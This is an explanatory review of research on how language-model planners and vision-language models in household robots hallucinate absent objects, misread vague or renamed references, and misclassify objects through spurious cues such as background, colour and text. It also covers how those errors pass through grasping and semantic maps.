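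Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that synonyms cause the fewest hallucinations overall, but for Claude 3.5 Sonnet they caused the most. Synonym errors are also milder. If the list has a "pail" and the model writes "bucket", the study counts a hallucinated object even though the pail exists. An executor that looks up exact names would stop there, but one that interprets sentences would probably pick up the pail.

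Models mostly named absent objects at lower rates in BEHAVIOR than in VirtualHome. With an unrelated scene, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet named none in BEHAVIOR, while GPT-4o's rate was still 31.9%. The researchers attribute the gap to how the requests are worded. A BEHAVIOR task such as placing a modem under a table already names nearly everything the goal needs, whereas a VirtualHome task such as writing an email leaves the model to add the computer and keyboard based on what usually goes with emails.

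### The washing machine and the soap

When Chakraborty and colleagues deleted both the washing machine and the soap from the object list for a clothes-washing task, the models tended to include the machine in the goal anyway but leave out the soap. More generally, deleting a task's central object caused more hallucinations than deleting a minor one. The researchers attribute this to co-occurrence bias, in which the model adds the machine because washing clothes and washing machines appear together so often in the training text.

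This may be right, but there is a simpler explanation. It is hard to write a goal for a load of laundry without a machine to put it in, while a goal without soap still looks complete. A model would therefore make the same choice if it only produced well-formed goals. A tester could separate the two explanations by deleting objects that are essential to a task but seldom mentioned with it, then comparing the results with those from deleting objects that usually go with the task but aren't essential. The study gives no separate rates for the machine and the soap.

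In BEHAVIOR, the invented objects have identifiers in the same format as the real ones. One model referred to a printer that appeared only in the request as "printer.n.01_1". When the request mentioned "books" and the object list had none, another output included two, numbered 1 and 2. Someone reading the goal without the object list would have no reason to doubt the printer or the books.

Some models write out reasoning before the answer, and this text serves as input to the answer. In two small models, versions of Llama and Qwen trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the text shows the missing object being added. It correctly stated that the washing machine was not on the list, then included one on the grounds that the task implied it. Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse with reasoning on than off when the scene was unrelated (36.0% against 18.4%), in line with the GPT-5.4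 Mini result a year later.

### Plans that name only real objects

A goal can be wrong even if every object in it exists. Asked to turn on a washing machine in a scene that had only a bathroom and a shower, one model wrote a goal to turn on the shower. When the task was to pick up and stroke a cat and there was no cat, the output included a note that there was no cat, but the goal was to pick up a pair of trousers. A request to wax the dust off a vehicle led to a plan to dust the bed and the door. Claude and Gemini models, which hallucinated least, produced these examples. None of the three counts toward either measure, because the objects in the goals exist. A simple program that compares the goal with the scene list would catch an invented washing machine, but it would also miss all three of these errors.

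The researchers took the outputs that named no absent objects and counted how many were refusals or empty goals, the correct responses to an impossible task. With an unrelated scene, the figure was 73.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 66.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 43.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.0% for Llama-3.3 70B. So even for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which did best, about a quarter of these outputs were still plans for an impossible task.

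When one needed object was deleted, the rates were far lower, between 2.7% and 20.0% for the five models tested. These rates are harder to interpret because the study counts every plan as a failure, and some plans with a part missing are sensible. For example, a person might prefer washing the clothes without soap to not washing them at all.

The models' goals weren't very accurate even on unaltered prompts. In VirtualHome, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's hallucination-free outputs contained about 68% of the goals in the reference answer, but only 28% of the goals it wrote were in that answer. Some of the extra goals may be harmless, such as closing a door that nobody mentioned.

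### What self-correction fixed

Chakraborty and colleagues then tested two methods for getting three of the smaller models to correct their own answers in VirtualHome. Knowledge-Augmented Feedback told the model only that its answer was inconsistent with the scene and asked it to try again. Self-Correcting Woodpecker listed the objects that the scene did not contain. The table gives $P_O$ in percent, without feedback and after each method.

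| Model and alteration | No feedback | General feedback | Missing objects listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, extra objects in request | 60.5 | 46.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-2 9B, extra objects in request | 81.0 | 65.5 | 5.3 |
| Qwen 14B, extra objects in request | 72.7 | 47.7 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3 8B, unrelated scene | 66.5 | 59.1 | 25.4 |
| Gemma-2 9B, unrelated scene | 66.8 | 60.6 | 34.7 |
| Qwen 14B, unrelated scene | 70.7 | 55.4 | 42.4 |

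Feedback that named the missing objects almost eliminated the stray microwaves and printers, which the task never needed. It worked much less well when the whole scene was wrong, because removing the invented objects then left nothing to plan with. Even after Qwen 14B was told exactly which objects were absent, its revised goals still mentioned 42.4% of them. General feedback barely helped in these cases, so asking a planner to "check its work" is unlikely to help much. Specific feedback also requires a source outside the model that can identify the missing objects. A simulator can provide this easily, but a real robot gets its scene list from cameras, which can miss or mislabel things.

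In a small additional test, the researchers gave three vision-language models the scene as an image, as text or as both. The models hallucinated extra objects from the request least often when given both and most often when given only the image. For Gemma-3 12B, $P_O$ was 36.7% with the image, 33.0% with text and 24.1% with both.

HEAL evaluates only the symbolic goal, so it does not show how many of these goals would have led to a wrong movement. A goal that includes a nonexistent washing machine might cause a harmless error message in one robot and make another press buttons on a wall. The study covers objects and some states, but not wrong counts, colours or positions. It tested models from 2024 and 2025. The Yeke results suggest that the basic problem persisted into 2026, but they come from photographs and a different scoring method, so the two sets of numbers are not comparable.

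### Names and clutter in the scene list

A planner's success also depends on which words the list uses. The clearest evidence comes from formal puzzles, where researchers can change every name without changing the problem. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, used Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, and renamed the terms for facts, such as "on-table" and "clear", in steps. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the usual terms to 40.0% with all of them renamed, and the model never declined to answer. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 solved 20 standard planning tasks, but none after random strings replaced all the names. Newer reasoning models are less affected by such changes, but Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities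 In LLM Planners*, still found renamings that cut planning success by over 70%.

So part of what looks like planning is knowledge of what words usually mean. This mostly helps in a home, because a scene list uses ordinary words. The greater risk there is probably a name that is misleading or too vague. If the list calls the glass cleaner "blue bottle", the planner can infer the contents only from associations learned in training.

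Irrelevant objects cause a different kind of error, in which the planner leaves out objects that the task needs. *Just-In-Time Scene Graph Growth* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave a small model, Qwen3.5-9b, 25 tasks with the needed objects always on the list, and added 0, 5, 10 or 15 unrelated ones. Over 1,194 requests, the share of needed objects that the plans included fell from 82.3% to 75.2%. The share barely changed for objects that the request named (98.5% against 98.1%), but fell from 68.1% to 56.3% for objects that the request only implied. In one example, the request was to pack a pair of glasses for travel, and the plan should have put the glasses in their case and the case in a backpack. With 18 objects listed, the planner stopped once the glasses were in the case. With only the three relevant objects listed, it finished the job.

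The planner needs its associations here because only general knowledge connects travel with a backpack, and a long list seems to weaken that connection. A builder can easily test whether the order of the list also matters by shuffling it and repeating the request.

### Vague references

People don't usually repeat an object's name once they have mentioned it. *REI-Bench* (Jiang, Zhou and Yang, 2025) tests how planners handle expressions like "it" or "the heated one", which can be understood only from the earlier conversation. Its household tasks come from ALFRED, a benchmark that runs in a simulator. A language model wrote a conversation leading up to each request, then replaced some or all of the explicit names with vague expressions. In some versions, the conversation contains misleading names, such as a family member called Mrs. Rose, or lacks some relevant details. *REI-Bench* has 2,700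 examples at nine levels of vagueness.

In one example, a person talks about making a baked potato and then says, "put a heated one in the sink". The planner wrongly chooses a plate, although it chooses the potato when the request contains the word "potato". The same model also identifies the potato when a person prompts it to think about what "a heated one" refers to.

Jiang and colleagues tested four planning systems with six small language models that could run on a robot. Vague references cut success rates by 7.4 to 36.9 percentage points. One combination paired Llama 3.1 8B with a version of SayCan that uses the language model, rather than a learned estimate, to judge whether a step is feasible. It succeeded in 57.7% of tasks when given only a clear request and in 46.9% when the request came with a conversation. Its success rate fell to 30.1% when the request was vague and to 22.1% when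 most of the conversation was vague too. Even the 57.7% is low, given that the researchers had kept only tasks that this same planner could complete from the original wording. Misleading names made little further difference.

The failures fell into two types. In an object omission, the planner fails to identify the target. In an execution error, it identifies the target but gives wrong or incomplete steps. For GPT-4o mini, object omissions rose from 7.1% of tasks with clear names to 46.2% of those with the vaguest names, while execution errors fell from 47.9% to 29.5%. Because a task that fails on the wrong object can't also count as an execution error, this fall doesn't mean that the steps improved.

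Jiang and colleagues argue that the models can interpret the references but fail to do so while also writing a plan. They therefore have the model rewrite the request in plain terms in a separate step, then plan from the new version. For Llama 3.1 8B with the vaguest references, object omissions dropped from 53.9% to 40.1% and total failures from 77.9% to 70.7%. Most tasks still failed, however, and the method made a small mathematics model worse. The study doesn't establish why the planner chose a plate. The planner may associate sinks with plates, or it may have picked the first plausible object in the scene. Testing the same request with a different set of dishes would help distinguish these explanations.

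### Programs that leave out the purpose

A short request leaves a language model more to fill in when it writes a program instead of a goal. *RoboInspector* (Ying, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested 216 combinations of task, wording and language model, 50 times each, in two systems, Code as Policies and VoxPoser. The tests covered eight tasks and eight models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The shortest wording gave only an action and an object ("throw the rubbish"). A longer one added the purpose ("drop the rubbish into the bin"), and the longest also included conditions such as the space the arm could reach.

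More detailed wording improved results on nearly every task. In VoxPoser, the average success rate for the rubbish task was 50% with the shortest wording, 59% with the purpose and 69% with the conditions. For opening a wine bottle, the rates were 14%, 18% and 27%. Part of the increase with the conditions may come from the scoring, because the conditions encouraged the model to reply that an object was out of reach, and the researchers did not count that reply as a failure.

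Ying and colleagues sorted the failures into four types. "Nonsense" is output that won't run as a program, mostly from the weakest models. "Infeasible" programs send the arm beyond its reach, and "Badpose" programs bring the gripper in at the wrong angle, the usual problem with the wine bottle. Only "Disorder", which means steps in the wrong order, is an error in the plan itself. In the rubbish task, for example, the program opened the gripper before the arm had reached the bin. Disorder was common with the shortest wording and much rarer when the request included the purpose, probably because "throw the rubbish" contains a familiar action but no destination, though they did not test what the models had learned about throwing.

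After a failure, the researchers manually saved the faulty program and gave it back to the model with a description of what had gone wrong. This second attempt raised average success rates by up to 35%, both in simulation and on a real arm. They tried only one round of correction. The method also requires someone to recognise that the task has failed, which is easier when rubbish is left on the floor than when a bottle of glass cleaner has been put neatly in the fridge.

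## How vision-language models misclassify the objects in front of the robot

A planner that works from a list of objects in the scene depends on the system that named them. On many robots this is an open-vocabulary classifier, which scores an image against any words the builder supplies and needs no training on those objects. If it labels the glass cleaner a sports drink, the planner can reason perfectly and still send the bottle to the fridge. Many such classifiers follow CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, and many VLMs use a CLIP-style network to process their images.

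### From a picture to a word

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a vector, a long list of numbers that works like an arrow pointing in some direction. The other turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million images from the internet, each with its caption, so that an image's arrow points in roughly the same direction as its own caption's and away from those of other captions. To label a picture, a program writes a short text for each candidate, such as "a photo of a sports drink", and measures how closely each text's arrow lines up with the picture's. The measure is the cosine similarity between the image vector $f(I)$ and the text vector $g(T_k)$:

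$$s_k = \frac{f(I) \cdot g(T_k)}{\|f(I)\| \, \|g(T_k)\|}.$$

The text with the highest score becomes the label. To get probabilities, the method in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) scales the scores by a temperature $\tau$ and normalises them:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}.$$

Suppose a camera photographs the bottle of glass cleaner twice from the same side, once alone and once beside two drinking glasses. The scores below are made up, and $\tau$ is 0.01.

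| Candidate text | Similarity, bottle alone | Probability | Similarity, beside glasses | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of glass cleaner" | 0.27 | 88% | 0.26 | 12% |
| "a photo of a sports drink" | 0.25 | 12% | 0.28 | 88% |
| "a photo of washing-up liquid" | 0.22 | 0.6% | 0.22 | 0.2% |

The bottle is the same in both pictures, but two small changes in the scores reverse the label. This can happen because CLIP summarises the whole picture in one vector, without representing the object separately. Captions for photos of drinks rarely mention the glasses beside the drink or the counter behind it, but during training these objects and the blue of the liquid all help CLIP match the picture with the word "drink". They still raise the score for "drink" when there is no drink. Cropping the picture to the bottle removes some of these cues, but not the colour or the writing on the bottle's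 label.

The probabilities are also relative to the candidates on the list. If the builder had left out "glass cleaner", the model would label the first picture a sports drink with a probability of 95%, although the picture's similarity to that text would still be 0.25.

### Backgrounds

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, measured how backgrounds affect CLIP's accuracy, using a set of animal photographs called CounterAnimal. They collected the photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings, labelled the backgrounds by hand, and kept 45 kinds of animal for which one CLIP model's accuracy depended on the background. That model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% in trees.

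Wang and colleagues chose the backgrounds by looking at where this model failed, which partly explains its large drop. The other CLIP models they tested are a fairer check, and their accuracy fell by 9 to 24 percentage points. Larger models and models trained on carefully filtered data lost less, but more data of the same quality did not reliably help.

They also worked out mathematically why CLIP's training produces this behaviour, using a simplified case with two kinds of animal. Each picture carries a signal from the animal, with an average strength of 1 and a variance of $\sigma^2$, and a signal from the background, with an average strength of $\mu$. In a share $p$ of the training pictures, the background is the usual one for the animal. On test pictures where the two disagree, the error rate is at least about $1 - \Phi(\kappa)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and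 $\kappa$ has the same sign as

$$\sigma^2 + 2 - 2\mu p.$$

If $p$ is close to 1, this expression falls to zero once $\mu$ reaches $(\sigma^2 + 2)/2$. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, this happens when the background signal is 1.5 times as strong as the animal's. At or above this threshold, the model gets at least half of these pictures wrong, which is no better than chance. In a follow-up experiment, adding the background to the captions didn't help. CLIP models fine-tuned on objects that each had a usual background colour did no better than an ordinary classifier.

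However, a drop in accuracy does not prove that the background caused it. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) re-examined CounterAnimal. To find which part of a picture a label depends on, they grouped similar patches into regions, blocked the model's attention to one region at a time, and recorded how far the picture's similarity to the chosen label fell. The CLIP model they tested misclassified 32.1% of the pictures with usual backgrounds and 46.6% of those with unusual ones, but the background was the main source of only 6.2% of the errors in the first group and 7.3% in the second. Background errors therefore rose from about 2.0% to 3.4% of all pictures, which accounts for about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference.

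Most of the errors were confusions between animals that look alike, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. The model also got some pictures right for the wrong reason. For example, it recognised a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, from the water around it. But the method may undercount the background's influence. If the model is using the animal and the background affects a close decision between jaguar and cheetah, the method still attributes the error to the animal.

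Agarwal and colleagues ran a controlled test, using an image-editing model to put objects from 33 categories into 20 backgrounds each. Accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, but hardly at all in some categories and by more than 50 points in others. The background was the main cause of 15.6% of errors, and this share roughly doubled when they also made the object smaller. For one small CLIP model, it reached 50.7%. A bottle at the far end of a counter takes up few pixels, so a robot that labels objects from across the room is more prone to this error than one that moves closer first.

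### Colour and writing

Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, gave CLIP 440,000 simple images of a shape on a plain background and used it to score texts of the form "the color of the object is ...". For a coloured object on a white, grey or black background, CLIP chose the right colour 92.9% of the time. For a white, grey or black object on a coloured background, it was right 0.15% of the time and gave the background's colour in nearly all the other cases. CLIP seems to count only bright colours as colours, so it could fail on a request for "the white cup" on a blue tablecloth.

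Text in an image can override colour. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used the Stroop test from psychology, in which the word "red" might appear in blue ink. On 90 such images, CLIP identified the word 97.8% of the time and the ink about 20% of the time. When they scrambled the letters into a nonsense word, about 78% of CLIP's answers matched the ink, so CLIP can recognise the colour when no colour word competes with it. Adding a word to a coloured image also changed the image vector more than adding colour to a word did.

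Six open VLMs that answer in sentences had the same weakness to varying degrees. When the written word and ink colour conflicted, Qwen2-VL, one of the six, named the ink correctly in 60.0% of images when asked a short question about its colour, but in only 31.1% when the prompt also told it to ignore the word. With other prompt wordings, its accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%. The six models are small and several are years old, and the strongest current models may do much better.

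Writing near an object can also make a vision-language model misclassify it. The photographs in *SCAM* (2025) show an object with an unrelated word handwritten on a sticky note. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which studies printed labels that mislead a household robot, reports that these photographs lowered accuracy by an average of 26% across 99 models. Relying heavily on writing mostly helps with the two blue bottles, because the words "glass cleaner" are the decisive evidence. It becomes a problem when the writing does not describe the contents, for example when somebody has refilled an old drink bottle with cleaner.

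### Models that answer questions about pictures

CLIP only compares a picture with texts. A VLM that answers questions can describe the scene and reason about it, which might be expected to protect it. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, tested this by automating the search for misleading cues. For each kind of object, GPT-4 proposes things that often appear with it, such as a road for a fire hydrant. An object detector then ranks a large set of photographs by how clearly each cue appears. The researchers take the photographs at the top and bottom of the ranking and ask the model under test whether it can see the object. The recognition gap for an object and a cue is

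$$P(\text{yes} \mid \text{object, cue}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{object, no cue}),$$

and a second gap, for hallucination, uses photographs that do not contain the object. Llama-3.2 recognised fire hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes and 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. It also reported a hydrant in streets without one seven times as often as in other pictures without one.

The table gives averages over the everyday objects in COCO, a standard set of photographs, in percent.

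| Model | Object present, with cue | Object present, no cue | False "yes", with cue | False "yes", no cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 96.9 | 86.4 | 6.8 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 95.3 | 80.1 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.2 11B | 95.0 | 80.0 | 18.1 | 3.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 7B | 95.6 | 79.6 | 21.8 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.0 | 67.6 | 11.2 | 1.4 |

For each object, Hosseini and colleagues reported the cue with the largest gap, so these results are close to worst cases rather than averages. Photographs without the cue may also differ in other ways, such as showing the object smaller or from an odd angle. But the false "yes" answers support the suspicion that a planner has more trouble noticing that a kettle is missing from a kitchen than that a rubber duck is.

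Instructions did not remove the gaps. When the prompt told the models to focus on key details and avoid misleading backgrounds, false "yes" answers in the presence of the cue rose from 9.5% to 16.4% for Qwen2-VL and from 12.5% to 24.6% for LLaVA. Naming the strongest cue in the prompt lowered the rate somewhat but left a clear gap. Part of the problem arises in the image network, before any language is involved. A simple classifier trained only on the output of a VLM's image network had an average recognition gap of about 6 points, similar to the full Qwen2-VL's gap on the same photographs.

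Comparing pictures with and without a misleading cue gives better evidence about causes. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) started from 11,225 multiple-choice image questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out the errors that seemed to come from a misleading cue, such as an umbrella that led the model to call a sunny day rainy. For each error, the team generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without, and kept the question only if at least one of three models scored at least 30 points lower with the cue. This left 124 cues and 1,364 questions. More than two thirds of the cues were either the most eye-catching thing in the picture or an object that usually accompanies the wrong answer.

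None of the 15 models scored above 35.0% on the 124 original questions, while guessing would score 40.7%. This is partly because the questions were selected from those GPT-4o got wrong, and models with similar training probably share its mistakes. The best model on the generated pictures, which are simpler, was o4-mini, which scored 50.5%, compared with 83.7% on ordinary questions from the same sources.

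Further training on the generated pictures raised a small Qwen model's score from 35.2% to 78.4% on cues absent from that training, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. Much of the model's normal performance apparently relied on the associations that the new training discouraged. Mixing ordinary questions into the training gave 64.8% on the unseen cues and 74.5% on ordinary questions, so a builder can choose a balance between the two. For a household robot, the right balance depends on how often the room is unusual and how serious a mistake would be.

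### The same grasp in 141 colours

Those experiments used photographs and no robot. *RoboView-Bias* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a robot's success depends on visual details that should not matter. It used 2,127 versions of one simulated task, in which an arm has to grasp a small solid object. The object appeared in 141 named web colours, and the camera was set to 21 positions on rings around the workspace, 9 slightly different angles (up to 6 degrees of rotation) and 9 distances. *RoboView-Bias* also varied the object's starting position, its shape and the wording of the request so that the results would not depend on one layout. GPT-4o and then human reviewers checked that the object was clearly visible.

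Liu and colleagues tested three systems. SimpleAgent consists of a VLM and a fixed rule for moving the arm. In the planner MOKA, a VLM describes the target in words, the description goes to the object detector Grounding DINO, and the VLM then chooses among points marked on the image. The third system was the VLA π0, which they trained further on 350 demonstrations of the task.

Their main measure is the bias coefficient. For one visual factor $V$, such as colour, and one fixed layout $c$, it divides the standard deviation of the success rate across the factor's values by the mean:

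$$CV(V \mid c) = \frac{\sigma_{v \in V}[SR(v, c)]}{\mu_{v \in V}[SR(v, c)] + \epsilon}.$$

$SR(v,c)$ is the success rate with value $v$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that avoids division by zero. The researchers average the result over all layouts. If a robot succeeded 80% of the time with half the colours and 40% with the other half, the mean would be 60%, the standard deviation 20 points, and the coefficient 33%. Each table cell gives the average success rate and then the bias coefficient, both in percent.

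| System | Colour varies | Camera position varies | Camera angle varies | Camera distance varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOKA with Qwen-VL-Max | 22.9 / 139 | 38.1 / 92 | 56.2 / 49 | 68.9 / 35 |
| MOKA with GPT-4o | 23.9 / 135 | 68.2 / 40 | 71.7 / 28 | 70.5 / 29 |
| SimpleAgent with Qwen-VL-Max | 47.8 / 107 | 38.1 / 96 | 12.9 / 197 | 34.6 / 93 |
| SimpleAgent with GPT-4o | 23.0 / 137 | 1.6 / 175 | 0.0 / undefined | 1.4 / 178 |
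| π0 | 53.9 / 38 | 30.2 / 85 | 57.8 / 37 | 44.2 / 53 |

All three systems succeeded less often with grey, white and other pale colours than with strong ones such as red. Each system failed completely from some camera positions and did better from others than from the original position. π0's success rate varied least across colours but dropped considerably when the camera moved a long way.

The coefficient has a weakness that matters for reading the table. It rises when a robot fails more often, even if the failures have nothing to do with colour. Liu and colleagues ran each task five times. If every attempt succeeded with the same probability $p$ whatever the colour, the five-run averages would still differ from colour to colour by luck, and the coefficient would be about

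$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{5p}}.$$

For π0, with $p = 0.54$, luck alone would give a coefficient of 41%, slightly more than the 38% in the table. The coefficient alone is therefore no evidence that colour affected π0, although π0's lower success with grey and white suggests some effect. For MOKA with Qwen-VL-Max, luck would give about 82%, compared with the actual 139%, and for SimpleAgent with the same model, about 47% compared with 107%. These figures are rough because $p$ also varies with the layout, but they suggest that the two planner-based systems had a real problem with colour.

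Liu and colleagues tested every combination of colour and camera position in a single layout, with ten runs each. They calculated the colour coefficient at each camera position and then measured how much it varied between positions, again as standard deviation over mean. This interaction coefficient averaged 57.1%. The reverse coefficient, which measures how much colour changed the sensitivity to camera position, averaged 29.5%. For MOKA the order was reversed, with 42.4% and 51.0%, so the reported asymmetry holds for two of the three systems. In all three, though, a colour test from one camera position is a poor guide to results from another.

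### Where the colour differences come from

Liu and colleagues think the robots probably inherited their colour preferences from the underlying vision models. The CLIP results on white, grey and black objects fit this explanation. But a robot's performance can also vary with colour for other reasons. A grey block on a grey table has weak edges, and shadows can hide it. π0's extra demonstrations varied the object's position and shape and the wording of the instructions, but not the object's colour, so any colour preference could have come from those demonstrations.

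The results for MOKA suggest that its failures come partly from outside its VLM. Replacing Qwen-VL-Max with GPT-4o raised success across camera positions from 38.1% to 68.2% but hardly changed success across colours (22.9% and 23.9%). If the colour failures came mainly from one VLM's associations, changing the VLM should have affected them more, unless both VLMs learned the same associations. The failures could plausibly come from the parts that the two versions share, including the detector.

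Liu and colleagues found a mismatch between the VLM and the detector, which had to find objects from the VLM's descriptions. The VLM described the same block as a "geometric object", a "block" or a "red block" on different occasions. When the researchers replaced the VLM's colour word with the name of a similar colour, the detector's confidence clearly rose in 17.8% of cases. In those cases the two models used colour words differently, so a description that was accurate by the VLM's usage was a poor search term for the detector.

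Several experiments could show that an association from training is responsible. The simplest is to give the VLM the robot's camera images, ask it to point to the object, and check whether it fails on the same colours as the robot. Changing the table's colour would show whether grey itself causes the failures or whether grey objects contrast poorly with the table. If the difference between colours then disappeared after developers retrained the vision model with colours balanced across objects, that would be strong evidence of a learned association. A tester could also put a green lemon next to a yellow ball and ask for the lemon. A robot that reached for the ball would be giving the usual colour more weight than the shape. This benchmark has little scope for such crossed tests because its scenes contain so few objects.

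The researchers also tried a remedy they call a semantic grounding layer. Before the robot acts, a VLM lists the objects in the scene with their colour, size, position and physical state. If several objects share a category, a set of rules picks an attribute that tells them apart, trying colour first and position last. The layer then rewrites the request, so that "stack the cube" becomes "put the small red cube on the larger cube". MOKA's bias coefficient fell by 54.5% in a test that varied colour and wording. SimpleAgent and π0 improved less, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the simplicity of the scenes.

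The layer makes the request more precise, but it doesn't check whether the VLM has chosen the right object. Colour and size do not distinguish the two blue bottles, so the rules would fall back on position and might produce "put the left blue bottle away". If the VLM had mistaken the drink for the cleaner, the detector would find the wrong bottle more reliably.

### Objects that look alike

Agarwal and colleagues found that most of CLIP's errors on animals were confusions between similar kinds. In *Confusion-Aware In-Context-Learning for Vision-Language Models in Robotic Manipulation* (March 2026), He, Kang and colleagues found something similar on a simulated robot. They used VIMA-Bench, a set of tabletop tasks whose instructions mix words with pictures of the objects. In their system, a language model writes the robot's program, a segmentation model cuts the objects out of the camera image,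 and GPT-4o decides which cut-out matches the picture in the instruction. They sorted the failures on several tasks by hand. On task 17, which takes several steps, recognition errors caused about 60% of failures, more than segmentation errors and faulty code combined. In many of the recognition errors, GPT-4o had picked the second-best match.

Their remedy uses two prompts. The first asks the model to look through all the images, identify the ones that are easiest to confuse, and describe the details that distinguish them. The second gives the model this description and asks it to choose the matching image and justify the choice. The table shows success rates, in percent, on tasks with familiar objects in new positions, and the average over 12 tasks with new objects.

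| How the system recognises objects | Task 17 | Average of 12 tasks | Average with new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.2 | 77.0 | 76.3 |
| GPT-4o, one plain question | 84.1 | 81.2 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4o, two prompts | 92.2 | 85.5 | 84.9 |

On task 17, the failure rate with a plain question was 15.9%. If 60% of those failures came from recognition, recognition errors accounted for about 9.5 points. The two prompts recovered 8.1 points, which would be most of those errors, although the researchers did not sort the remaining failures to confirm it. The prompts helped less on other tasks, and on task 7 success fell slightly, from 92.2% to 91.6%.

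He and colleagues describe the errors as shortcut learning, in which the model makes a quick, superficial match. They did not vary any cue, so their results do not show that the model relied on a spurious association. It may have failed to compare fine details, which would also explain why a prompt helped here when prompts did little in the SpurLens tests. The SpurLens tests gave the model a single photograph and asked whether an object was in it, while He and colleagues gave it several cut-outs side by side and instructions to look for the differences. A comparison with an equally long prompt that did not mention confusable objects would show how much the specific advice contributed.

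The first prompt should lead the model to describe the two blue bottles as alike in shape and colour but different in their labels, which is the information it needs before choosing. This works only if both bottles are in view. If the cleaner is hidden behind the kettle, the model cannot compare it with the drink, and the drink, a plausible blue bottle, is the best match available.

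## How a wrong label becomes a wrong grasp

Once a robot has mistaken the drink for the cleaner, it still has to reach the bottle, close its fingers on it, lift it, carry it and put it down. In a modular robot, separate programs handle these steps. Some use the label and others use only shapes and distances, so the mistake can affect one step but not the next.

In *TiPToP*, Shen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built a system that processes geometry and object names separately and combines them late. A camera on the robot's wrist takes one stereo picture before the arm moves. One branch of the software estimates depth from the picture, turns it into a cloud of points in space and proposes places where the gripper could close, all without using object names. The other branch sends the picture and the instruction to an earlier version of Google's ER planner, which returns a box and a name for each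 object, together with a goal such as On(crackers, tray). A segmentation model then traces each object's outline, and the software assigns each proposed grasp to the object whose points are nearest. A motion planner searches for a sequence of picks and places that reaches the goal, and the arm carries it out without further camera input.

If someone tells this robot to put the cleaning fluid away and the ER planner attaches the name "cleaning fluid" to the drink, the table gives the cupboard as the drink's destination. This robot plans from a single picture, so the rows on the map, the grip force and the carrying rules come from other systems.

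| Step | What the label decides | What the geometry decides | Effect of the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The name on the outlined object | Outline, size and position | The error starts here |
| Entry in the map | What a later request will find | Where the object is | Amplified: it outlasts the picture |
| Choice of target | Which object the arm goes to | Little, unless two objects share a name | Amplified: the robot commits to the drink |
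| Approach | Only the end point | A path without collisions | Ignored |
| Grasp pose | Usually nothing | Where and at what angle the fingers close | Ignored |
| Grip force | In some systems, the guessed mass and friction | How far the fingers open | Caught if touch can correct the guess |
| Transport | In some systems, rules such as "keep upright" | Which obstacles to avoid | Ignored, or amplified if a rule goes missing |
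| Release | The destination | Where on the shelf the bottle fits | Amplified: the drink ends up under the sink |

Since the drink's outline and position are correct, a firm grasp doesn't show that the robot is holding the right object. The motion planner will even move obstacles to reach a mislabeled object, just as the robot in one of Shen and colleagues' examples first moves a soda can that blocks the crackers it needs.

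### The label in the map

A robot that works in several rooms can't keep everything in view, so it records the objects it recognises in a semantic map, which attaches object labels to places. *OpenBelief-Nav* (2026) points out that such maps often compress all the observations of an object into one label while the robot is still building them. The robot then can't recover the discarded possibilities without running recognition again. If three distant pictures suggested a drink and one close picture showed the words "glass cleaner", the map may store only "drink".

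Naming errors in these maps are common. *How Well Do Vision-Language Scene Graphs Serve as Memory* (2026) evaluated a memory of this kind on 8,335 video frames. The memory contained 24.1% of the object types it should have, and 57% of its false entries were types that appeared nowhere in the episode. The model often called a dining table a side table, and six types of furniture made up 61% of the false entries. Requiring several sightings before an object counted did not remove these errors.

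Taking several pictures of an object reduces naming errors only if the errors are independent. If a model misnames an object in 20% of pictures at random, the chance of three wrong pictures in a row is 0.8%. If it misnames the same fifth of objects from every angle, the error rate after three pictures is still 20%. Spurious associations probably cause this second kind of error, because the misleading feature, such as a liquid's blue color, is visible from every angle.

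Mapping systems can correct some labeling mistakes that vary between images, but not always reliably. In *Point-Level Refinable Semantic Mapping for Spatial Understanding* (2026), a detector mistook a plastic bag for a pillow in some frames, which put a false pillow in the map. Later frames lowered the system's confidence in that entry until it disappeared, while the real pillow stayed. *A Scene Language Model for Open-Vocabulary Scene Mapping* (2026) shows a map that labels a dartboard as a wall clock. The paper's model can delete earlier mistakes, but it sometimes deletes valid objects as well.

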